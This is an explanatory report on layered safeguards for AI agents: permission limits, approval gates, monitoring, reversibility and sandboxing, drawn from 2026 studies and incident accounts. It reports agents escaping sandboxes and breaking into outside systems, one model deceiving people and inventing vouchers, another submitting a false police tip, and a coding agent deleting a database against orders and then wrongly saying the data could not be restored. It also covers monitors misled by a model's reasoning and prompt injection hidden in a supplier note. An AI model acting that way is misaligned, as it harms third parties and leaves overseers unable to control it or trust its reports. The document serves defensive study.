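| Compensation | Recovers $60 if the customer pays | Recovers $600 if the customer pays |

The price rule saves $540 without anyone finding out whether the headphones were broken. No automatic limit in the table stops the false $60 claim. A limit of three refunds per customer per year would block a customer's fourth refund, but not the first three.

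### Fixed rules and learned screens

A fixed rule gives the same answer every time. If the limit is $60, the code rejects a request for $61 whatever the customer's story, and anyone who reads the rule can predict the result. A learned screen, such as a classifier or a language model that judges each request, can take the story into account and detect signs that the photograph is faked. But its answers can vary, and a clever customer may be able to influence them.

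*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) measured some of this variation. A language model labelled tools by their consequences, such as spending money or deleting something. When it labelled ten difficult tools ten times each, five got different action labels in different runs, while ten clear cases got the same labels every time. In a simulation where users banned a whole category, mislabelling let through 14% of the tools in that category. Even a strict rule can therefore fail if it relies on learned labels and those labels are wrong.

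The main weakness of a fixed rule is that it can't take account of meaning. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file called report.csv, which it then asks to send. The tool and the recipient are both permitted, so a rule applied only to this request gives no basis for refusing it.

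Rules can also cover the history of a request. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that records which messages and results may have influenced each action. One of its rules blocks any message to an outsider that depends on untrusted content and contains sensitive information. This rule would stop an attacker's email from making the refund agent send out a customer's records. But it would also stop the agent from answering an honest customer's email with details of their order, because the email is untrusted and the order is private. The shop would need an exception for messages to the customer's own address.

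Koch (2026), in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, suggests that requirements are best suited to automatic rules when the harm must be prevented beforehand, software can observe the relevant facts, and the rule is precise and needs little judgement. In Koch's example, a purchasing agent may order only from approved suppliers and needs a person's approval for orders above €5,000. Both limits meet these criteria, but "rank suppliers fairly" doesn't, so Koch leaves fairness to system design, audits and human review.

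### Experiments with checks before each action

Uchibeke ran a public contest in which people tried to talk an AI banking agent into making unauthorised transfers. Under a permissive policy, 588 of 788 attempts (74.6%) succeeded. Under the strictest policy, none of 879 did, even with a $5,000 prize on offer.

The comparison is much weaker than these figures suggest. Uchibeke describes the strictest policy as "zero capabilities, $0 limit", which is roughly like removing the shop's refund tool. The result confirms that the software still blocks actions when people have persuaded the model, but it doesn't show how much useful work a realistic policy would block. Uchibeke also founded the company that develops and operates the system.

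Hossain and colleagues measured both security and usefulness. Their software tracks which files an agent has made from which sources, and checks each important action against the user's original restriction. It reduced the number of attacked runs in which one agent carried out a forbidden action from 52 to 6 out of 120, while completed harmless tasks fell only from 104 to 100 out of 120. A second agent had similar results. Both agents used small models, so the figures may not apply to the strongest ones.

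The software also needs complete records. When some events were missing, it caught 64% of the violations that built up over several steps, down from 86% with complete records. Agents completed fewer harmless tasks too, because the software blocked any action it couldn't assess.

### Keeping instructions apart from data

Prompt injection works because a model reads its instructions and its data as the same kind of text. Some designs separate the two by having one model plan the work using only the trusted request, while another model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted material. Designs may also use information-flow control, in which software labels every piece of data by how secret and how trustworthy it is, and passes these labels on to anything the agent makes from that data.

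In *SPA* (2026), the agent writes its entire plan before it reads any new outside data. Only four of 949 attacks succeeded, and the agent completed 53% of tasks without an attack. Strict information-flow rules stopped those four attacks too, but cut task completion to 29%. Most rejected plans broke the rules by passing untrusted data to a sensitive tool. The refund agent has to do this when it passes an order number from a customer's email to the refund tool.

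The low attack rate may be partly due to the benchmark, AgentDojo. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) does not use it because leading models already resist its attacks without added defences. This concern may apply less to SPA, which used a small model.

APPA tries to recover the lost usefulness. When the agent has to read something untrusted, it opens a temporary copy of itself that can return only a few fields chosen in advance. For the shop, these could be an order number, a sum and one of five reasons for a refund. A hidden instruction to email the customer database doesn't fit into any of those fields, but a lie about broken headphones can still get through because "arrived broken" is one of the five reasons.

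When APPA blocks an action, it also lists permitted ways to proceed. For example, a large refund might need a manager's approval, which then applies once, to that exact refund.

Kravchenko and colleagues observed no successful attacks in 1,320 protected runs across two benchmarks. The runs repeated only 44 task designs, so this is weaker evidence than 1,320 different attacks would be. The agents completed 64% to 77% of tasks on one benchmark and 87% to 91% on the other, which simulates office work. When the researchers removed the suggested ways forward, one model's completion rate on the office tasks fell from 88% to 35%. When they removed the temporary copies instead, it fell to 56.5%. No attacks succeeded in either case, so the blocking provided the security and these features mainly preserved useful work.

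| Protection | Attacks that succeeded, without and with it | Useful tasks completed, without and with it |
|---|---|---|
| Uchibeke's strictest policy, compared with a permissive one | 74.6%, then 0% | Not measured |
| Hossain and colleagues' check, first agent | 43%, then 5% | 87%, then 83% |
| Hossain and colleagues' check, second agent | 48%, then 6% | 92%, then 88% |
| APPA on office tasks, compared with permissive versions | 30–40%, then 0% | 90–93%, then 88–90% |
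| Strict information-flow rules added to SPA | 0.4%, then 0% | 53%, then 29% |

How a company divides work between agents also affects how much usefulness they lose. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) finds that giving sensitive tools only to particular agents can reduce this loss. The shop could have one agent talk to customers and another hold the refund tool. Palumbo and colleagues report that their history-based rules were as secure as information-flow control on AgentDojo and let agents complete substantially more tasks.

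### When people approve everything

Many systems send uncertain cases to a person. Waghmare and Sufi applied their approval rules to recorded agent runs. The rules would have required approval in all 29 attacks that the researchers could trace to a particular action, while a simpler rule requiring approval before every change would have done so in 18. But the rules would also have produced 1,904 requests during 1,209 harmless runs, and approval helps only if people read the requests.

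Hossain and colleagues tested this with 80 volunteers, who each judged 12 requests from an agent. Half of the requests broke the user's instructions.

| What the approval request showed | Unsafe requests approved | Proper requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a full log | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
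| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

Only 20 people used each version, so the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts at all.

Suppose the shop's staff review 1,000 large refunds a month, of which 10 are fraudulent and worth $500 each. If these rates carried over, replacing the short description with the fullest version would cost about $94 more in staff time and prevent $1,540 in losses. Staff would also refuse about 58 more honest customers, which could easily cost the shop more than the fuller description saves. Reviewers who see one bad request in 100 may also be much less alert than volunteers who see one in two.

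People do become less careful. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the request didn't make the effects clear, for example because it showed a command that ran a script but not the script's contents.

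In a simulated day with 113 people from outside the software industry, Yan found that standing rules worked less well than reviewing each action. The agent proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task. People who reviewed every action individually blocked 60% of those seven, while those who first set rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action blocked 40%.

The "never" rules automatically blocked all 31 actions they covered. But people chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. The study was small, and Yan didn't assign all of the participants at random. Still, it suggests that the shop should decide its firm limits in advance instead of leaving every case to whoever is on duty.

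*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) reports that commercial agents often force users to choose between frequent approval requests and an automated reviewer they barely control. A gate can reduce the number of requests. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes one that first refuses forbidden actions, then allows low-risk ones, and sends only the rest to a person. The shop could refuse refunds above the order price, allow other refunds under $50, and have staff review the rest. Isolation can also reduce requests. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that automatic approval inside a sandbox cut Claude Code's approval requests by 84%.

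### Why limits might come first

One reason to start with control of consequences is that companies may not know how a model will fail. In *SoK*, a survey of attacks on agents, Dehghantanha (2026) advises companies to assume that a model may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it. Palumbo and colleagues likewise make no assumptions about why an agent attempts an action. The price rule works the same way whatever the cause, whereas a test or a learned monitor usually has to anticipate more of the ways a model can fail.

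This advantage disappears if the agent can change the limit, as a strong programming agent might. Palumbo and colleagues therefore exclude any policy that lets the agent change that policy or the software that enforces it.

Ng and colleagues add that people can see when someone has exploited a formal rule and fix the rule within hours, whereas a model that has learned to exploit its training objective can fail silently. This is true of rules that block too much or produce an obvious loss, but a rule that is slightly too loose can also fail silently for months.

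The next reason is that limits bound the worst case, while testing and monitoring mostly reduce how often bad cases happen. For a daily cap:

maximum loss = daily cap × days until someone notices

In the earlier hijacking example, the $5,000 cap would limit the loss to $150,000 even if nobody noticed for a month.

The same cap might not reduce average losses. Bad refunds of $50,000 a month come to about $1,700 a day, which could fit under the cap. The shop needs limits on each order or customer to reduce those losses. A daily cap also lets an attacker block honest customers' refunds until the next day by using up the $5,000.

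Supporters can also argue that much of the engineering already exists. In IT Brew's *7 tried-and-true controls for agentic AI*, Gartner analyst Meghan Hollis says companies can build a sandbox from firewall rules and separated networks, and that "we've been doing this for decades." Aaron Beardslee of the security company Securonix already restricts agents to specific network connections.

That supports permissions and isolation well, but undo less well, because so few of the works in the survey of agents with memory offered any rollback. The article also lists logs and monitoring among its established controls, so familiarity alone isn't a reason to build limits before monitoring. A better reason is that a simple cap takes less work to build than a good monitor and doesn't need anyone to read alerts.

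### A watched agent and a reversible one

Imagine two AI agents that issue refunds for a shop. A monitor immediately detects every wrong refund the first agent issues, but nobody can stop the agent or recover the money. Nobody watches the second agent, but the shop can reverse any of its actions within 24 hours.

Suppose each agent makes three wrong $500 refunds a day. The first agent costs the shop $1,500 a day, although the shop has a complete and accurate list of its losses. The second agent also costs $1,500 a day, because nobody looks for mistakes before the 24 hours run out. Neither arrangement saves money by itself unless someone outside the shop reports a mistake. Customers who receive too little will probably complain in time, but those who receive too much probably won't.

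A small addition makes them very different. If the first shop gets an off switch, it can stop the agent after the first wrong refund of the day. It still loses $500, and honest customers have to wait until the agent is running again. If the second shop adds an evening review that catches 80% of wrong refunds, it recovers $1,200 of the $1,500 on average and the agent keeps working. Reversal works whenever:

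time to notice + time to reverse < time before the action becomes final

Being able to undo an action therefore makes monitoring much easier, because a reviewer has a day instead of a second to respond, but it doesn't replace monitoring. A cap or a permission can prevent harm with nobody watching, so the argument for building control of consequences first applies mainly to limits set in advance.

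The shop can get fairly close to the second arrangement by holding every refund for a day before sending it to the payment processor. Customers already wait days for their money, so one more day may be acceptable, especially if the shop holds only large refunds.

### Harm within the agent's permissions

An agent can cause harm using only what it has permission to do. Uchibeke acknowledges that the system checks each action separately, so somebody could split a large transfer into many small ones. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents can stay within their permissions and still go beyond the task, and that they often look for another route after a refusal. If the shop's code refuses a $600 refund, for example, the agent might offer $600 in store credit instead. A cap should therefore cover the total value the agent can give away across all its tools.

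Defenders of limits can answer that better rules take earlier actions into account. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, tracking earlier steps raised the share of multi-step violations caught from 20% to 86%. But a shop can't tell from a record of earlier steps whether a customer is lying about a pair of headphones. Caps limit how much the shop can lose to these lies, and it needs monitoring to reduce the remaining losses.

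### What nobody can take back

Leaked data is the clearest case of harm that no one can undo, but limits set in advance don't depend on undoing it. Least privilege restricts an agent to the customer record it is working on, and an allowlist of recipients can keep it from sending that record to a stranger.

Harm from persuasion is harder to limit. A chatbot might convince someone to ignore a medical symptom using only words, so limits on its tools would not help. The company can restrict the chatbot's topics or number of users, but judging whether a particular answer is dangerous requires a test or monitor that considers what the answer means. The argument for building limits first is therefore much weaker for systems that mainly affect what people believe.

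### Limits that cost too much useful work

The best limit for security can be a bad choice for the business. Suppose the refund agent saves $30,000 a month in staff time, and the savings are proportional to the number of tasks it completes. SPA's strict rules cut task completion from 53% to 29%, and the same relative drop would cost the shop about $13,600 a month. A drop like the one from Hossain and colleagues' check would cost about $1,200 a month.

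Some of this lost usefulness comes from poor design. APPA's results suggest that agents complete many more tasks when the system offers them a safe way to continue after a refusal. A company can also start with the limits that disrupt legitimate use least. A rule against refunding more than the order price affects almost no honest customers, so the shop can add it long before deciding whether stricter information-flow rules are worth the disruption.

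### Limits set up wrongly

Every guarantee about a limit depends on somebody setting the limit correctly. *SPA* warns that wrong policies can reject safe work or admit unsafe work, and Kravchenko and colleagues say that mistakes in the settings can create false assurance. Palumbo and colleagues' guarantee doesn't cover harmful actions that the policy permits. Sandboxes can also fail, as in OpenAI's July escape.

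Testing helps, but it has to do more than confirm that the software follows the policy. Waghmare and Sufi ran 738 checks on their rules, and all gave the expected result. They point out that the expected results came from the same rules, so the checks couldn't reveal whether the rules were right. A more useful test for the shop is trying to get a forbidden refund in as many ways as possible, including as store credit or replacement goods.

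It is safer to begin with limits that are too strict, because honest customers will soon complain when the shop refuses a proper refund, but a fraudster who finds a gap will keep quiet. The shop can then loosen a limit when the complaints justify it.

The shop also needs to test its ways of undoing harm. When Waghmare and Sufi tried the documented way to reverse a commit in Git, a tool programmers use to track changes, it didn't fully restore the earlier state if a merge had been in progress. The shop should try restoring a backup and cancelling a held refund before launch, when a failure would do no harm.

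## What each layer did in the AI incidents of 2026

The refund agent is a made-up example, but several organisations published detailed accounts of real incidents in 2026. Agents broke into other people's computers, tried to deceive people and misused public websites. Most of this happened during cybersecurity tests, where an agent has to break into a practice target. The accounts describe which layers were working at the time, and some include experiments that tested which other layers would have stopped the agent.

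### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July, agents in an OpenAI test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that come with its products, as developers often do in capability tests, and relied on a sandbox to keep the agents off the internet. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the damage, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

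OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* shows that staff had several chances to stop the agents earlier:

- **Around May 26:** An internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents through a shared software service, and saw agents reach the internet without permission.
- **June 27:** A security monitor raised an alarm about unusual scanning inside the research network. Staff traced it to ExploitGym and advised that the test didn't need to stop.
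- **July 5:** The shared service had crashed, and a second alarm led staff to discover that agents had taken control of it. They rebuilt the service, closed the flaws they knew about and restarted the tests on July 7.
- **July 8:** Agents reached the internet through the rebuilt service, using a different flaw.
- **July 11 to 13:** Agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private code repositories.
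- **July 16:** Hugging Face announced that someone had broken into its systems.
- **July 19:** A third alarm at OpenAI led staff to stop the tests. The next day they found evidence that their own agents were behind the break-in.

The monitor worked on June 27, two weeks before the break-in. Staff worked out that the agents were using the shared service to pass messages and move through the network. A more accurate monitor wouldn't have helped, because people who could have stopped the test then decided not to. The information also wasn't shared widely, and on July 5 the leaders responsible for handling incidents still didn't know how significant the messages between agents were.

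Stopping the test on June 27 might not have been enough by itself. OpenAI did stop after the second alarm, but restarted two days later with a sandbox that still depended on the same service. Agents got through the rebuilt service less than 48 hours after it came online. Narrow limits are weak because closing one flaw does nothing about the next. After July 19, OpenAI removed the service from that research environment and at first blocked all outside connections.

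Slow reactions also made the damage inside OpenAI worse. The July 19 alarm came at 12:03, but staff did not begin stopping the tests until 17:37. During those five and a half hours, the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for one of OpenAI's security tools.

Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI did. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but only as a customer worried about its own data. When OpenAI got in touch again on July 20 about stolen credentials, Hugging Face had already replaced two of them.

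### Whether OpenAI's usual safeguards would have worked

OpenAI says that the safeguards in its products would have detected the agents' conduct. It checked several of them afterwards, along with a monitor that it now uses internally:

| Safeguard | OpenAI's finding |
|---|---|
| Filters against dangerous cybersecurity work | They would have flagged the models' answers in the test as unsafe |
| The standing instructions and software of its coding product | In early experiments, the tendency to attack systems outside the task could fall to less than 1% of its previous rate |
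| A blocking monitor that reviews risky actions | In early experiments, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that OpenAI checked |
| The current monitor of written reasoning | It would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in |

The first finding doesn't show whether the filter would detect an agent that misbehaves during ordinary programming. ExploitGym's tasks require a model to attack software, so a filter against such work would block the tasks themselves, and nobody could run the test with the filter on.

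The reasoning monitor is more relevant because it can run during a hacking test without spoiling it. But an alert a day early would have prevented the break-in only if staff had acted on it, and on June 27 they had two weeks to act. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm. It is also building a way to end tests automatically when nobody responds. The 30-minute rule probably matters more than the new monitor, and a much smaller organisation could copy it in an afternoon.

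### Anthropic's unlocked test environments

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to look for similar cases in its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents:

- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. It gained access to a database with several hundred rows of real data.
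- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software registry. Fifteen real systems installed it in about an hour, before the registry's own security systems removed it. The model then used credentials from one of those systems to get into a security company's infrastructure.
- An unreleased research model broke into one company's application, realised that the company was real and stopped.

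Anthropic and Irregular, the contractor that built the tests, had misunderstood each other about the setup. This left the machines connected to the internet, so the models didn't have to break out of anything. Anthropic had told the models in its instructions that they had no internet access.

In September Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. According to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*, the model accidentally made its practice target unreachable. It tried eight times to quit the task, couldn't, and then attacked someone else's machine. A working way to quit would have been a very simple control, and it might have prevented the attack.

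Nobody noticed any of the four incidents when they happened. Anthropic found the January incident about seven months later, and it found the earliest of the other three after about three months. The two affected organisations that the company managed to reach in July hadn't noticed either.

Anthropic had the evidence all along in its stored transcripts, but it generally had automated monitors review only a sample of them after the tests, so most went unread. Even the July review missed the January incident, because the AI search that picked out runs with possible internet access overlooked some. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and had Claude read 9.2 million of them. It found no other incidents as serious as these four.

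### "A single layer of defense"

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company had largely relied on "a single layer of defense", the configuration of the test environment. It says the company should also have had explicit limits in the instructions, a process for checking that a sandbox is sealed, and monitoring that can intervene during a run.

The second of these probably offered the most protection for the effort. A short program that tries to reach the internet before each test, and cancels the test if it succeeds, would have prevented all four incidents whatever the models were inclined to do. It takes far less work to build than a monitor that interprets an agent's actions. It wouldn't have helped OpenAI as much, because OpenAI's sandbox had no direct internet connection for the program to detect, and the agents made their own way out.

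Hiring a contractor didn't add an independent layer either. *Исследователи уличили ИИ-агентов Anthropic и OpenAI в создании фальшивых личностей*, a Russian-language news article in The Insider, reports that a configuration error at Irregular also connected OpenAI's agents to the internet. Two competing developers therefore had the same weakness for much the same reason, and neither could have found this correlated failure by looking only at its own systems.

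Anthropic now asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards to check the sandbox before each test, monitor runs live and end any that exceed their permitted scope. It also asks them to phrase limits as instructions, such as "you should not access the internet". The old wording said that the model had no access, which gave Claude a reason to doubt that the websites it found were real.

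### What Anthropic's audits missed

Anthropic tests each model's tendencies before release, but those audits didn't show that Mythos 5 would behave this badly. The company had never tried a hacking exercise that had no solution within the permitted scope and gave mixed evidence about whether the surroundings were real.

Afterwards it built one. Across 150 runs, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action 82% of the time, such as planting malicious software or deceiving someone. At that rate, two runs would have had a 97% chance of revealing the problem. The audit failed because nobody had thought of the situation, not because it ran too few trials.

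The 82% is probably higher than the rate in real use, because an AI auditor runs the scenario and tries to bring out bad behaviour, and the models in these runs correctly believed that their surroundings were simulated. The comparison between models is more useful. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, took severely harmful actions in 31% and 33% of runs.

Mythos 5 also stood out in ordinary software and data work. Anthropic gave models tasks that they couldn't finish without getting past a simulated sandbox. Mythos 5 tried to get past it in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. A company that uses agents for programming should therefore take the incidents seriously even if it never asks an agent to attack anything.

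Anthropic had a weak warning about Mythos 5 before releasing it. It had trained two versions, one with and one without tasks that reward a model for accepting a legitimate obstacle instead of working around it. The version without these tasks did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the gap was within the normal variation between training runs. Staff found that version much more usable, so Anthropic released it. The company now considers leaving out the tasks a mistake.

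People also sometimes overruled correct warnings. Anthropic's automated monitors look for flawed training tasks, such as those a model can pass by cheating. Human reviewers dismissed some of these alerts as false alarms, so the flawed tasks stayed in use longer. To test the effect of such tasks, Anthropic trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 on tasks that reward cheating. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face incident, that version carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while none of the eight normally trained models did.

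### Which monitors would have caught the models

Anthropic also ran several of its monitors on the records of the first three incidents. The results are the most detailed evidence so far on how different monitors handle the same harmful conduct.

| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filters against dangerous cybersecurity work | Would have blocked it | Would have blocked it | Would have blocked it |
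| Claude Code's blocking monitor | Denied 66% of actions | Denied 55% | Denied 7% |
| After-the-fact monitor that reads the model's reasoning | Flagged about 1% of actions | Flagged about 50% | Flagged the incident, but only because the model wrote about the harm |

Anthropic adds that its new blocking monitor, built after the incidents to detect attempts to escape a test, reliably catches this kind of behaviour.

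Anthropic's filters reacted to the instructions almost immediately, for the same reason that OpenAI's would have. But when Anthropic tested the filters on the models' actions alone, they still flagged more than 40% of the turns in each incident, many of them before the model had reached the internet. This result is better evidence than OpenAI's because it doesn't depend on the wording of the assignment.

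The share of actions the Claude Code monitor denied is only a rough guide to whether it would have prevented harm. The software brings in a person after three consecutive denials. If each denial were independent, any three consecutive actions by Mythos 5 would have had about a 29% chance of all being denied, so the software would probably have brought in a person quickly. For the research model, the chance would have been about 1 in 2,900. When blocked, Opus 4.7 generally gave up its attack on the real company, while Mythos 5 often tried a slightly different version of the same action.

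The low figure for the research model may be due to the monitor's instructions, which told it to allow legitimate hacking exercises. The attack looked much like one. A monitor can't easily enforce a boundary when forbidden and permitted actions look the same and differ only in whose computer they affect. A network rule can enforce that boundary by allowing connections only to the practice target.

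The after-the-fact monitor had a worse problem, as it accepted Mythos 5's repeated claims in its reasoning that its surroundings were simulated. When Anthropic showed it only the instructions, actions and results, without the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50% of actions instead of 1%. But the research model's reasoning helped the monitor, which found nothing suspicious in that model's actions and results alone.

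Neither version alone would have caught all three incidents. Running both would have, at about twice the cost. Anthropic has instead added a monitor with instructions aimed at incidents like these, and says it is working to make the original monitor harder to mislead.

### The UK government's test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave its agents internet access so that they could find and use their own tools, as a real attacker would. It isolated them from its other systems but hardly limited what they could do to outsiders, and it had the models' cybersecurity filters switched off.

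Shivam reports in *UK's AI watchdog catches Anthropic and OpenAI's agent going rogue in test* that AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models between July 25 and 28. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of these and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and invented people to vouch for it.

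The project required a human reviewer to approve code, and the reviewer rejected the submission even though the agent pressured them. This control worked, but it belonged to the project and AISI had no part in it.

AISI's own monitoring worked fairly well once there was something to detect. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, a security monitor flagged a connection through an anonymising network, and staff ended the runs and isolated the machines within about an hour. OpenAI took more than five times as long just to begin stopping its tests on July 19. However, unusual network traffic triggered AISI's alarm, so an agent that deceived people over an ordinary connection might have continued until someone read the transcripts.

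AISI later replayed the incident to find out why Mythos 5 had done it. According to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, researchers gave the model a summary of its actions so far and let it continue. They then edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The model attacked just as often, even though it often agreed, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful.

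In July, Anthropic thought Claude would probably have stayed off the internet if its instructions had clearly set out which systems were in scope. AISI's result makes that harder to believe of Mythos 5, though telling a model that its target is real is different from forbidding it to attack. Opus 4.7 seems easier to steer with words, since it went ahead much less often when Anthropic added clues that the attack was unauthorised.

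When Anthropic ran its own replays from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models (Kumari, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*). This is a good argument for evaluation when an organisation is choosing between models, because choosing a different one would have prevented most of these attacks. Anthropic also says its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately. That is plausible given its tests on the earlier incidents, but AISI wasn't using those systems.

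### A false tip to the police

On October 9 Anthropic published a report on less serious cases, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Search Engine Journal describes one in which Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, was working through sample tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was an appeal for information about an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia, and the model submitted a made-up tip, written as if by someone who remembered seeing a person near the scene.

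The police department's spam filter caught the false homicide tip before it reached investigators. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*, the model sent the tip on July 18, and Anthropic found it 72 days later, on September 28, and told the police on October 7. The department called the delay "unacceptable".

Anthropic's instructions had told the model not to log in anywhere or share personal information, but they didn't cover submitting forms. Manheim and Homewood warn about this kind of gap in specification. Anthropic had also reserved its strictest internet limits for hacking tests and other high-risk work, and browsing random pages presumably looked harmless. Sorting tests by what the agent can do would have worked better than sorting them by subject, since any agent that can submit forms on live websites can mislead a stranger.

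Two other cases show why such a limit belongs in software. In one, a model submitted a real government form after its practice copy either failed to load or closed by accident. In the other, testers told Haiku 4.5 to stop before the final submission, but it submitted several times because it expected one more confirmation page. The model apparently meant to follow the instruction. A program that blocked submissions to outside websites would have stopped it despite its mistake.

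Anthropic responded by cutting off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it has confirmed that its security and monitoring reliably catch such behaviour. This meant dropping some public tests and moving others offline. Few organisations know more about monitoring agents than Anthropic, and it still put this broad limit in place first.

Anthropic reports that its new detection measures blocked every reported case in testing. This was to be expected, since Anthropic already knew what the cases looked like. A better test would use cases it finds after the measures are finished.

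### Tasks that nobody could complete

Many of these incidents began when an agent couldn't do what it had been asked to do. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks agents discussed in messages to one another, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Three of Anthropic's four incidents began after a model had trouble reaching its practice target, and many cases in the October report involved unclear or impossible tasks.

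Anthropic now asks its partners to confirm that every exercise has a solution before they run it. Testers can easily take this precaution without knowing how the model might misbehave.

It helps less after launch, because customers often ask for impossible things. The refund shop can't stop people from demanding refunds that its policy forbids, or guarantee that the payment processor never goes down, but it can test what the agent does in those situations. A few dozen conversations in which the correct response is to give up would be a sensible early evaluation, and would probably reveal more than the same number in which everything works.

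### Failures outside testing

Incidents in ordinary use are usually less well documented, because the companies involved rarely publish full records. In one of the best known, in July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin reported that a coding agent made by Replit had deleted his project's live database, even though he had told it to make no changes. The agent told him he couldn't restore the data, but he tried and it worked.

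Here the instructions failed and nothing in the software prevented the deletion. The user noticed the problem, and the damage was limited because the deletion could be undone. Replit's chief executive announced that the company would separate test databases from live ones. That limit, set in advance, would have stopped the deletion without anyone having to predict why an agent might try it.

The October report includes a milder case from everyday work at Anthropic. An employee was using Mythos 5 for research when the model found that a state agency's public website gives every visitor an access token. The model used a token to search a database that the agency charges for. Every step used something the website had provided, so a monitor looking for stolen passwords or broken security would have had little to flag.

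In the third case, a layer was missing. Anthropic's biological-weapons filters did not run on contractor chats for eleven months. According to The Next Web, about 50,000 people had access, and there were about 133 million exchanges. A filter that isn't running raises no alarms, so it looks the same as a working filter that has found nothing.

### How far the incidents can settle the order

Most of these incidents happened in tests where someone had deliberately removed safeguards and, in many cases, asked the agent to attack something. A shop can't use them to estimate how often its refund agent will misbehave. They also make isolation look unusually important, because it was often the only layer left. In a normal product, filters, standing instructions and a blocking monitor might have stopped the agent before it reached the edge of its sandbox.

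Companies wrote most of the accounts of their own incidents. The dates and server counts are probably reliable because the victims could contradict them, but the interpretations are less reliable. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and said that Claude had believed it was in a simulation. In September, it withdrew the claim about Claude's belief after finding that the models' reasoning was biased towards continuing the task. OpenAI had two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, assess its models' behaviour. Anthropic agreed to let METR investigate its incidents with access to transcripts and staff.

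The experiments testing which monitors would have worked are also limited because they mostly run a monitor over a fixed record of what the agent did. A blocked agent might have tried something else, as Mythos 5 often did in the few cases where Anthropic let it continue. The results are therefore better evidence that a monitor would have noticed the attack than that it would have stopped it.

Finally, nobody publishes a report when a layer works. Suppose agents try to leave a sandbox 1,000 times. The sandbox stops 990 attempts, a monitor stops five of the remaining ten, and the other five become public incidents. The five reports will show both layers failing every time, even though the sandbox stopped 99% of the attempts and the monitor stopped half of the rest.

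Counting failures is therefore a bad way to rank the layers. It is more useful to ask how one additional measure would have changed each incident. The last column of the table gives the investigators' answer where they published one, and otherwise the fix the company chose.

| Incident | State of the layers | Who noticed, and when | What would have stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit's agent deletes a live database, July 2025 | Instructions ignored; no limit on deletion; restore worked | The user, soon afterwards | Separate test and live databases (the company's fix) |
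| Claude Opus 4.6 attacks a third party, January 2026 | Isolation set up wrongly; filters off; no working way to quit | Anthropic, after about seven months | Proper isolation |
| Three more Claude models attack real organisations, from April 2026 | Isolation set up wrongly; filters off; monitoring mostly limited to samples | Anthropic, after up to about three months; the registry removed the malicious package within about an hour | Proper isolation, the usual filters or the new blocking monitor |
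| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face, July 2026 | Isolation broken; filters off; monitor raised an alarm, but staff let the test continue | Hugging Face, within five days; OpenAI raised an alarm after eight days and made the connection after nine | The usual product safeguards, or the reasoning monitor if staff had acted on it |
| Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in the UK test, July 2026 | Internet open by choice; filters off; network monitor working | AISI, within three days, with containment about an hour after the alarm; a reviewer rejected the malicious code | Anthropic's internal monitoring, according to Anthropic |
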